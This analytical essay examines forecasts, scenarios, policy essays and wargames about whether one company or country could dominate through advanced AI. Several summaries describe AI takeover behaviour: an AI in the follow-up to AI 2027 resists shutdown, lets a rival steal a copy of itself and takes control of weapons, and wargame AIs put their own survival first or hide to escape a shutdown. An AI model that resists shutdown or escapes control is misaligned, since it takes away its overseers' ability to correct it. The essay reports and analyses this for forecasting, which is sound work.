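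The speed of takeoff in AI 2027 is also uncertain. Over the course of 2027, AI in the story goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming everyone at everything. AI 2027 says this could happen up to five times faster or slower, so it might take from about ten weeks to five years. A two-month lead would cover most of a ten-week takeoff but only a thirtieth of a five-year one.

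Alexander was more doubtful about the speed than most of his co-authors. In *My AI Opinions*, he quotes his earlier remark that there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". This estimate covers only the pace of events, not the theft, the committee's vote or who ends up in power, so his probability for the whole story must be much lower. His role was mainly to make the text engaging, and in *Introducing AI 2027* he declines credit for the forecast.

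In 2026, he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, which he defines as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gave a 25% chance that AI will clearly surpass the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields less than a year after AGI. The scenario requires both, and if they were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. His estimate for the scenario could be near 20% only if the two usually happen together, for instance because AI that is good at AI research brings both forward, or if he was applying a looser standard.

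Todd found that events had so far moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, superintelligence would arrive between about spring 2028 and spring 2029 instead of December 2027. But nearly all of the scenario's acceleration happens in 2027, so a good match up to 2026 is only weak evidence about what comes next.

### A closer race between American companies

In the scenario AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has a large lead over its American competitors. That lead looks less realistic now that Google and Anthropic have traded first place in public rankings. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, acknowledged in early 2026 that several companies were competing for first place, and it expected this to continue through 2027.

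Its second scenario puts OpenBrain only one month ahead of two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2. OpenBrain is again the first to build an AI better than people at AI research, but this time the AI fights back when it expects the company to shut it down. The AI secretly lets China steal a copy of itself, then forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI.

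OpenBrain gains little from being first. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris in October, and the government orders OpenBrain to shut down its best model because the model is probably hostile. By early November the United States has fallen behind China. The president then forces OpenBrain to sell most of its computing power to Elaris, whose model looks more trustworthy, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead.

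OpenBrain's escaped AI publishes its own weights and persuades more than a dozen governments to use it. It and its Chinese ally gain control of weapons in several countries but estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. This figure is a calculation by characters in the story, not the group's forecast.

The hostile AIs settle for a deal that gives the Chinese AI 50% of space, OpenBrain's former AI 25%, and Elaris's AI the remaining 25%, which it manages for the United States and its allies. On Earth, countries eventually join a world government led by the United States. One country again dominates the planet, but the company that first built the most advanced AI does not.

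The scenario's main author, identified only as Steven, was surprised by how closely its ending resembled the slowdown ending. He wondered whether this reflected something about the world or only his own lack of imagination, since he had borrowed the idea of Consensus-1. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that a closer race would make no difference.

The differences are also hard to attribute to the closer race because he changed several other assumptions: the AI resists shutdown, the government is more competent, and building AI with the intended goals is slightly easier.

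He explains how close competition could matter. Companies would be more reluctant to slow down for safety, but they would also release powerful models sooner to raise money, which would alert the public and the government. More companies would produce a wider variety of AIs, making it more likely both that at least one was safe and that at least one was hostile.

Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found its rapid upheaval followed by a treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He took it seriously because similar things often happened in the group's tabletop exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and "won everything", or a world war might have broken out. He also admitted that the original slowdown ending was flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight.

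One reader wanted the group to name real companies. The reader argued that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have behaved differently in the past, so the future could depend on which of them leads and even on which comes second. The reader thought invented names made sense at first but now hide information that forecasters could use.

### Scenarios with slower progress

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios built mainly around two questions. One is whether AI research automates itself and produces rapid progress, or whether progress levels off. The other is whether one dominant actor controls the development of advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

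The group chose these endings partly to provoke thought and help governments test their policies, so they don't necessarily have a 10% chance each. A set like this may include unlikely futures because they would be hard to prepare for.

In the "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run short of good training data and investors lose interest. Smaller models run on phones and laptops, and officials stop believing that AI will give anyone a decisive military advantage. In one of its endings, a leading company makes a breakthrough in 2027, but rivals hire away its researchers and learn how it was done. Four months later, another American company has a comparable model and publishes its weights. The lead is longer than OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent but much less valuable, because AI isn't rapidly improving itself.

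The "Big AI" scenario is closer to corporate dominance. China lacks advanced hardware and falls behind, the United States restricts open models, and a few companies take control of the market. In the "silicon blackmail" ending, a handful of firms have so much control over AI that governments can't challenge them. A forecaster who expected this might still give a low probability to a single dominant company.

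The future Alexander considers most likely is also slower than the scenario he helped write. In *My AI Opinions*, he describes AGI arriving in 2031 and automating more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. Superintelligence that can produce a century of technological progress in a year arrives around the same time, roughly six to eight years after AGI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain announces AGI in July and has superintelligence by December. Alexander doesn't specify which company or country leads, but a two-month lead would matter little in a takeoff lasting years.

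Several of these scenarios influenced one another, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scenarios would be. The Centre for Future Generations gathered feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events in the four-way race.

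## Essays on national AGI projects and deterrence

Policy essays about AI often start from the possibility that one country will dominate the world, but they seldom estimate its probability. They discuss how long a lead would have to be to be decisive, when a government project might begin and what politicians should do. Readers who want a probability have to infer it from the advice, but very different probabilities can support the same advice.

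### The lead that Aschenbrenner calls decisive

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He thought a lead of one to three years could be enough. He compared such a lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years of military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but lost the ground war in 100 hours. It lost more than 3,000 tanks, while the coalition lost 31.

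He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War.

Aschenbrenner also found it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Six months at ten times the normal pace amounts to only five years of normal progress, so the claim needs a different argument. He had in mind a takeoff of only a few months, in which case the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking them. Chinese models are currently about three to nine months behind, so today's gap would be decisive only if that argument is right.

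An obvious weakness of the comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner answered that superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces first. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. But all this equipment has to be manufactured, and he thought China might outbuild the United States. China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. If manufacturing limits how fast the equipment can be deployed, a country that is a year behind in AI but builds faster might never become defenceless.

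He also wanted a long lead for safety reasons. A six-month pause to check that an AI is under control would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he wanted it to offer China and others a deal: if they gave up building superintelligence, the United States would share the peaceful benefits and not interfere in their affairs. This is milder than conquest, but a country that could enforce such a deal on everyone else would come close to being a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

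*Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post, objected that he had not properly considered a pause in AI development. It also called him too pessimistic about international cooperation and too optimistic that AGI wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Aschenbrenner did warn of "tremendous" incentives to strike first, but he didn't say how much they reduced the chance of an American victory.

He had also explained why he thought a good treaty was unlikely. Arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more gained little. With AI, a country that secretly broke the treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months. This argument depends on the claim that a lead of months is enough. If a cheat needed a two-year lead, inspectors would have much longer to catch it.

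Lawfare pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed him, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of American government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He called his main claim "descriptive", meaning that he expected the project whether or not people liked it. He also thought the alternatives were worse. In his view, no startup could stop Chinese spies from stealing a superintelligence, no chief executive should command the world's most powerful weapon, and a private developer might be able to overthrow the American government.

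In the project Aschenbrenner described, AI labs and cloud companies might form a joint venture with the government, or work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Defense Department. Because the project need not involve nationalisation, his prediction and a forecast that gives a low chance of a government takeover could both be right.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. One commissioner told Reuters that China was already racing towards it. A journalist who went through the commission's 793-page report found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations, and no evidence for the commissioner's claim. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet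 Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States, when in fact it had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had dozens.

The journalist also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". One reader replied that such mistakes mattered little if AGI was close, and that the 2017 Chinese plan the journalist had cited was poor evidence of China's current intentions. The journalist accepted that the plan wasn't the best guide, but he thought it telling that a commission looking for evidence that China was racing to build AGI had found none.

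Other critics doubted the comparison with the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argued that secrecy works best when a technology has one hard step that rivals can't reproduce. For most military technologies, a country has to control a whole industrial base to keep its advantage. *Soft Nationalization* called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic because AI already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. Its authors expected the government to take control gradually.

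Events in 2026 fit the gradual version better so far. During a contract dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, reportedly to make the company hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms. In June, Fortune (2026) discussed whether the government might take stakes in AI companies, as it had in the chipmaker Intel. Owning a stake wouldn't necessarily let officials decide what a company trains.

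*How did Leo do* checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in March 2026. One reader responded that Aschenbrenner had done well for someone writing two years earlier, except perhaps about the race with China. That exception matters because he expected fear of China to be one of the main reasons for a government project.

### Why rivals might sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agreed with Aschenbrenner that if only one country had superintelligence, it might be able to dominate all others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American Manhattan Project because they expected China to stop it.

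They imagined the project as a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. China could watch it by satellite. China would be in danger if the researchers lost control of the AI and at America's mercy if they succeeded, so it would have good reason to attack before the project was finished.

The authors called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They described an escalating series of attacks:

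1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, for example by tampering with data.
3. Hackers openly attack the datacentre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles hit the datacentre or its power plant.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Burying the datacentre would make a missile attack harder, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Burying it also wouldn't protect it from hackers or disloyal employees.

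If they are right, the chance that a national project leads to dominance is the product of at least three probabilities. The project must survive sabotage, keep control of its AI and produce something powerful enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The authors give no number for the first, but they call the sabotage relatively easy. They also think that losing control would be "highly likely" in an all-out attempt to automate AI research. Suppose a reader takes these phrases to mean a 70% chance of being stopped and a 70% chance of losing control, and gives a controlled AI an 80% chance of being powerful enough. The chance of dominance is then

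0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07.

This 7% is an inference from invented numbers, and Hendrycks and colleagues might reject it. But it shows why people who take superintelligence very seriously can still think a bid for dominance would probably fail.

Sabotage could prevent dominance without doing permanent damage. If one country is three months ahead of another and a cyberattack sets it back four months, it falls a month behind. The new leader then becomes the target. Repeated attacks would tend to keep the two countries close together.

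The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both rivals built nuclear weapons. Their best example of actual sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China have them.

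*Against racing to AGI* (2025) approved of deterrence as an alternative to a race because it would slow both sides down, but its authors worried that AI could help a project detect spies and block cyberattacks. Rivals could then deter the project only by threatening to fire missiles, which would be much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to prevent this by keeping AI projects vulnerable. They suggested that countries agree not to fortify their datacentres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. They said countries could also allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project is breaking the rules. They recommended enough security to keep out well-funded terrorists, but not the most capable states.

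Aschenbrenner gave almost the opposite advice. He also expected rivals to consider attacking the leader's datacentres, but he wanted the government to defend them and lock down the labs. The disagreement is mainly about whether this defence can succeed. If it can, the leader has a better chance of dominating, and its rivals have more reason to attack before the defences are ready. Wargames have tested how people playing governments respond to this sort of pressure.

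### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures in which transformative AI has arrived, and argues for policies that would keep the United States and its allies ahead of China.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months, and growing | A few months |
| Chips | Chinese companies have little access to American ones | They smuggle them, buy them legally or rent them abroad |
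| Copying American models | The government has disrupted it | It continues |
| World market | Most countries use American AI | Cheap Chinese AI is spreading quickly |
| Cybersecurity | The United States and its allies are safer | They have no advantage over China |

Anthropic supports three policies to bring about scenario one. The government would enforce export controls more strictly and extend them, help labs stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. The company thinks these measures might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It doesn't estimate the probability of either scenario or how much the policies would change the odds.

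The forecast depends mostly on computing power. The essay cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which stricter controls leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. More computing power lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them find better algorithms, so Anthropic expects the advantage to compound.

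Some observers think that controls will push Chinese labs to innovate or will speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power, and that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began. Neither reply rules out that the controls could help China in the long run, but a scenario set in 2028 leaves little time for that.

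The two scenarios leave out leads of between a few months and a year. Moderately successful policies could produce a nine-month lead, so the choice may be less stark than the scenarios make it look. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with the cheap Chinese models that do well in scenario two.

Neither scenario involves world domination. Anthropic avoids treating the competition as a race with a finish line, and thinks a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them more widely. But the lead in scenario one falls within the one-to-three-year range that Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. Anthropic expects such a lead to deter Chinese aggression and encourage cooperation on safety. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect it to encourage sabotage, because they think superpowers won't accept a large disadvantage in AI. If they are right,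 a policy that produces a longer lead could also make that lead less likely to last.

### How to infer odds from advice

Advice to race towards superintelligence makes sense only if racing has a better expected result than the alternative. Let *p* be the chance that racing ends in dominance. Let W be the value of winning, L the value of racing and losing, and C the value of cooperating instead. Racing is better if

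*p*W + (1 − *p*)L > C,

which, as long as winning is better than losing, means that

*p* > (C − L) ÷ (W − L).

Suppose someone values winning at 100, losing at 0 and cooperating at 60. Racing is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 60%. Other values give very different thresholds:

| Belief | W | L | C | Race if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation would work | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |
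| Cooperation has a 10% chance of working, and otherwise the rival wins | 100 | 0 | 6 | 6% |
| Losing means war or an AI takeover | 100 | −100 | 60 | 80% |
| Dominance by any country is worse than cooperation | 50 | 0 | 60 | Never |

These thresholds are inferences from illustrative values, not the authors' forecasts. Aschenbrenner's view of treaties is closest to the second row. With those values, he could recommend a race even if he gave the United States only a 7% chance of dominating. He may well have thought the chance was much higher, but his recommendation alone doesn't show that. Metaculus forecasters were also pessimistic about cooperation in June 2026, when 144 of them gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI before 2029.

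The third row is closer to the views of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who fear that a race will end in war or human extinction. Someone with those values would oppose a race even with a 75% chance of winning it. Their advice against racing therefore doesn't imply that they think dominance is unlikely, though their argument about sabotage does. Their alternative to a race is deterrence, which they expect to work by default without a treaty, so C would have to be the value of a tense stalemate.

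The formula leaves out races that nobody wins. A country may race mainly to avoid being dominated. Suppose racing gives it a 5% chance of dominance, an 80% chance of a balance of power worth 60, and a 15% chance of defeat worth 0. The expected value is

0.05 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 53.

If a country that stays out of the race is equally likely to end up with a balance or in defeat, the expected value of staying out is only 30. So the country should race, even though it has almost no hope of dominating.

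Advice about a single policy is even weaker evidence of which scenario the adviser expects, because the advice depends only on how much the policy changes the odds. For example, scenario one might be worth 100 and scenario two 0, with stricter export controls subtracting 2 in either case. The controls would then be worth having if they raised the chance of scenario one by more than two percentage points. Anthropic could reasonably support them whether they raised that chance from 10% to 15% or from 80% to 85%, so its support wouldn't show which scenario it considers more likely.

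### Forecasts of government control

Forecasting platforms have several questions about the projects that these essays recommend or oppose, but the events they cover differ considerably. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers individual AI projects as well as companies. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers only leading labs such as OpenAI. A Kalshi contract described by Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, resolves yes only if the government takes "operational control" of a private AI company or project by the end of 2029.

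Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"* has a much lower bar. A government investment of $10 billion in a single AI project is enough, even if the project is about AI safety. After betting on Yes, one trader commented, "Oh wow 10B is nothing." Forecasters predict a date for Metaculus' *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?*

| Event | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast found | Participants |
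|---|---|---|---|
| First AGI comes from a government project (Metaculus) | 11.2%, October 2025 | 11%, October 2026 | 97 |
| US government takes control of an AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | 20%, November 2025 | 23%, June 2026 | 111 |
| US government owns or controls a major lab before 2029 (Manifold) | | 23%, September 2025 | 9 |
| US government takes operational control before 2030 (Kalshi, from Octagon AI) | 34%, 16 April 2026 | 43%, 18 April 2026 | Unknown |
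| Public US or Chinese project by 2027 (Manifold) | | 42%, April 2026 | 7 |
| Public US or Chinese project by 2030 (Manifold) | | 77%, April 2026 | 7 |
| Launch of a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI (Metaculus) | Median May 2028, in December 2024 | Median February 2028, in October 2026 | 91 |

The forecast for a government project building the first AGI has hardly moved since October 2024, when it was 10%. In December 2024, 69 forecasters answering MaxR's question gave a 12% chance that the first AGI would come from a nationalised organisation. The higher figure is slightly odd, because a nationalised organisation would normally be part of a government project and so should be no more likely to build the first AGI. The gap probably reflects differences between the groups of forecasters.

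The Kalshi price fell by nine points on 16 April and rose by the same amount two days later. Octagon AI found no explanation for either move, so 43% may be a poor measure of what traders as a whole believed. The two Manifold markets are also very small.

In October 2026, a quarter of Metaculus's combined forecast for the launch date was on dates before 10 July 2026, which had already passed. Some forecasters had presumably stopped updating their predictions. Without those dates, the median would be later than February 2028.

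Metaculus forecasters expected AGI in November 2030. Taken at face value, their forecasts suggest that a big government project will probably begin before AGI arrives, but that a company will still develop it first. A project launched in 2028 might have too little time to overtake the companies, or it might pay them to do the work. If it pays them, the forecasting question's rules would determine whether the government counts as the developer.

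A forecasting workshop run by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, used stricter definitions and produced a higher estimate. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that six professional forecasters and five policy experts gave an average 34% chance that a government-led project would build the first AI that makes research on algorithms ten times faster. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether to start and stop the AI's development and also acquired the finished model.

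The 34% assumes that such an AI is first developed in the United States by the end of 2035. The workshop divided it among five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government leads a group of labs | 14% |
| One company works under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government lab builds the AI | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company's project midway | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company to build the AI | 3% |

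Some of the gap between 34% and Metaculus's 11% could come from definitions. If only a government lab or a nationalised project counts, the workshop's total is 8%. Adding the group of labs raises it to 22%. Metaculus's question also doesn't require the AI to come from the United States by 2035, and AGI may arrive later than AI that speeds up research tenfold, which would give the government more time to step in.

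The participants also disagreed among themselves, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. Several of the experts had worked in defence, energy or intelligence, which may have helped them understand better how governments take over projects or led them to overestimate how readily governments do so. When asked what a perfectly informed forecaster might say, participants gave an average range of 11% to 61%. Three hours of discussion hardly changed their estimates.

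Before participants made their final forecasts, the organisers showed them that the government had led 78% of past American megaprojects but only 23% of important AI developments. A statistical model that gave equal weight to five such categories put the chance of government leadership at 59%. Participants' forecasts were well below this, partly because they thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to respond. Unlike a new weapon, an AI that speeds up research also might not attract much attention in Washington.

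Participants gave an average 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project if it succeeded. Multiplying the two averages (0.34 × 0.46) gives about a 16% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the first such AI, under the same condition.

Under the workshop's definition, a project counts as private if a government takes over the AI only after a company has finished it. The chance that a government ends up in control of the first such AI could therefore be higher than 34%.

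## How strategy games about the AI race end

In strategy games about AI, also called wargames or tabletop exercises, people play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself, and a facilitator works out the results of their moves. In most games, players face other people who can spy, bargain or attack without warning, whereas a scenario's author decides what every side does. In three sessions whose endings players described, no company or country came to dominate.

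Researchers connected with Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, the game with the longest published record. The AI Futures Project runs an exercise set in the world of *AI 2027*, and RAND runs short crisis meetings called Day After AGI exercises. The rules differ a good deal:

| | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project's exercise | RAND's exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | US and Chinese governments, and usually two companies | US president, China, company heads, the AI and others | Senior American officials |
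| Turns | Two years each | A few months each | Two, a week apart in one scenario |
| AI progress | Depends on the teams' research | Follows the pace of *AI 2027* | Fixed in a script |
| Who decides the results of moves | A facilitator, with dice | A facilitator | Nobody, because RAND writes both turns in advance |
| End of play | A team deploys the most advanced AI, or one side gains a decisive advantage earlier | In one session, the group judged who would win | Players advise the president |

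### What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games had eight to 12 players, in teams of two or three. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

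Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind its players think of and decides where to put its research effort. Teams commit to their moves before they know what the others are doing, and they can keep moves secret. The facilitator then works out the results of all the moves at once. Every team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power, which affect whether its actions succeed.

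Research moves a team along a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on which others. The tree's fourth and last level is AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In almost every game, when a team is about to deploy such an AI, the facilitator asks whether the team wants to wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll decides whether the AI is safe.

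Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how often one company, country or AI came to dominate. They mostly describe frequencies in words:

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| More than one team develops the most advanced AI on the final turn | Often |
| The game ends early because one side has a decisive strategic advantage | Not frequently |
| The runner-up attacks to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
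| The two governments race each other directly | In a large minority of games |
| Teams agree to slow down or develop the AI jointly | In a few games |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| A team delays deployment because of an imminent safety concern | Never |

"Often" might mean 30% of games or 80%. The authors summarise the pattern as "winners take all rather than winner takes all", which suggests that one side didn't usually dominate. But one side could also have come to dominate on the last turn, and the authors don't report how many games ended with only one team deploying the AI. At least one game probably did, because they discuss games that China "won" and games in which a single AI system emerged as dominant.

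Counting the endings also requires deciding whether an alliance is one actor. The Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as a single team, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate. American companies tended to side with their government but deceived it more often. If China and Tencent won together, one person might count it as dominance by a country and another as a shared victory.

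The rules make shared victories more likely. A turn lasts two years and the facilitator resolves all moves at once, so two teams that finish on the same turn may count as tied even if one would have been a year ahead. The facilitator also sometimes announces an important breakthrough as an independent discovery, which lets everybody use it. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months could be decisive, and a game with two-year turns can hardly test his claim.

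A shared victory is also more dangerous under these rules, because each team rolls separately for safety and one unsafe AI is enough to make the outcome unsafe. If each AI has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome is 70% when one team deploys and about 34% (0.7³) when three do. The safety of real AIs might be correlated, for example because the companies all used the same training method, and each extra AI would then add much less risk.

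The runner-up's attacks are more informative about dominance. Teams that had fallen behind often used hacking or military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. They sometimes did so even when the leader had worked hard on safety, because they feared that a rival's values would rule the world permanently. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted much the same behaviour in their essay on sabotage. The games came before the essay, so the players weren't following it, though they may have had similar ideas from elsewhere.

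Teams also stole AI models or research secrets in nearly every game. Late in the game, one alliance often led in AI while the other led in cyber power. A team could therefore lose its lead in the final turn, even after hours of successful research.

Cooperation was rare and fragile. When teams signed a treaty to slow down, the facilitator could ask each one in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to cheat. Games went better when players began building trust early, agreed on strict inspections or paused before reaching AGI. But the authors thought such pauses were perhaps less realistic, and even when every team kept to a treaty, a dice roll usually decided the ending.

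Players often objected to an ending in which a single company becomes rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the objection might reflect sound judgment about markets or a failure of imagination, and pointed to the East India Company's power in the 1700s. If players don't try for corporate dominance because they find it silly, its absence from the results is poor evidence that companies couldn't achieve it.

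The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Three of the four authors designed the game, ran the sessions and then supplied the memories the study is based on. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, and they had discussed their experiences with each other for years, so their recollections aren't independent. The game also has no start-up players, although start-ups have built some of the best AI. A team playing Microsoft stands in for its partner OpenAI.

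### Sessions set in the world of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's standard exercise starts in April 2027 of its scenario. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a session with about a dozen players, with each 30-minute round covering a few months. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The dice gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. His forum post introduces the game but doesn't include the ending.

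Another player has described two sessions with different assumptions about which government was cautious. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second session, China was the worried and competent power. It considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable, but the AIs won easily. The player thought bargaining power explained the difference between the sessions. In the first, the United States proposed the pause and could threaten to keep racing, which would probably bring it victory but carried some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had reason to accept any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid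 of opposing the United States to support it.

When China was the cautious power, it had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't care about the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, but the game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time.

Control over AI became very concentrated in that second session. According to a comment on the player's account, AIs running in OpenAI's datacentres made up about 20% of the world's AI population at first and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups of AIs held roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. This is close to the corporate dominance that some people expect, but OpenAI did not end up ruling the world.

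The AIs gained influence largely by persuasion, since everyone important needed an AI adviser to keep up. The player doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive. Missiles destroyed many datacentres in the game. Each month of Taiwan's chip production then equalled a larger share of the world's remaining computing power, so Taiwan became even more important.

A fourth account, *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* in the newsletter The Real AI, describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, whose players included AI thinkers and former government officials. The AI openly turned against people, and governments responded by unplugging AI servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI had hidden on a few computers. The players lost, but they did not play out the AI's victory. At the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably find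 a way to expand its power. The shutdown had also removed any friendly AIs that might have fought it.

Together, the four accounts give this count:

| Ending | Sessions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One company or country dominates | 0 | |
| One AI dominates | 1 | The Washington exercise, from the group's judgment of what would happen next |
| AIs win, but it is unclear whether one or several | 1 | The session with a cautious China |
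| Several human actors keep power | 1 | The session with an American-led pause |
| No ending given | 1 | Adler's post |

This table involves some guesswork. The player who described the American-led pause reported only that "the humans" won. Several powers had signed an agreement, so they probably shared the victory. In the session with a cautious China, AIs with different instructions often came into conflict, so the winners may not have been united. Some accounts leave out where and with whom people played, so two of them could describe the same session.

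Three known endings are far too few to estimate how often one human actor wins. Suppose 63% of all sessions ended with a company or country in control. The chance of seeing no such ending in three randomly chosen sessions would be

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

By the usual 5% standard, the three endings are compatible with any true rate of dominance from zero to about 63%. To bring the upper limit down to 5%, organisers would need 59 games in a row to end without a dominant company or country, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. The Intelligence Rising study covered only 43 games in total.

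The organisers would be better placed to make such a count. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, their appeal for a developer, describes the exercise and its favourable reviews but doesn't tally the endings. Kokotajlo said that rapid upheaval followed by a treaty often happened in the exercises. This is the closest the organisers come to a count, and it suggests that shared endings are common but doesn't show how common.

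### RAND's exercises stop before anyone wins

RAND has run far more exercises than either of the other projects. In late 2025, Girven, writing for RAND's AGI centre, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all players. At two hours a run, that is an average of 13 or 14 players. A later page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of runs in the hundreds.

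Not all of these exercises are about a race. In ten runs described in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

The scenario closest to the question of dominance is Two Moonshots, which RAND had run six times by October 2025. In it, American intelligence reports that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players' advice depended on how valuable they thought it was to be first.

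Players who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues don't report how many players held each view. Many players wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy regulations or access to sensitive government data.

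If real officials reason like these players, estimates of how likely dominance is could affect whether it happens. A government that puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 50% might join a race it would have avoided at 5%, and its rival might then join too.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, in which a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and players must advise the president without knowing who did it. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anybody's control carried out the attack. If China was responsible, players wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China to stop it spreading.

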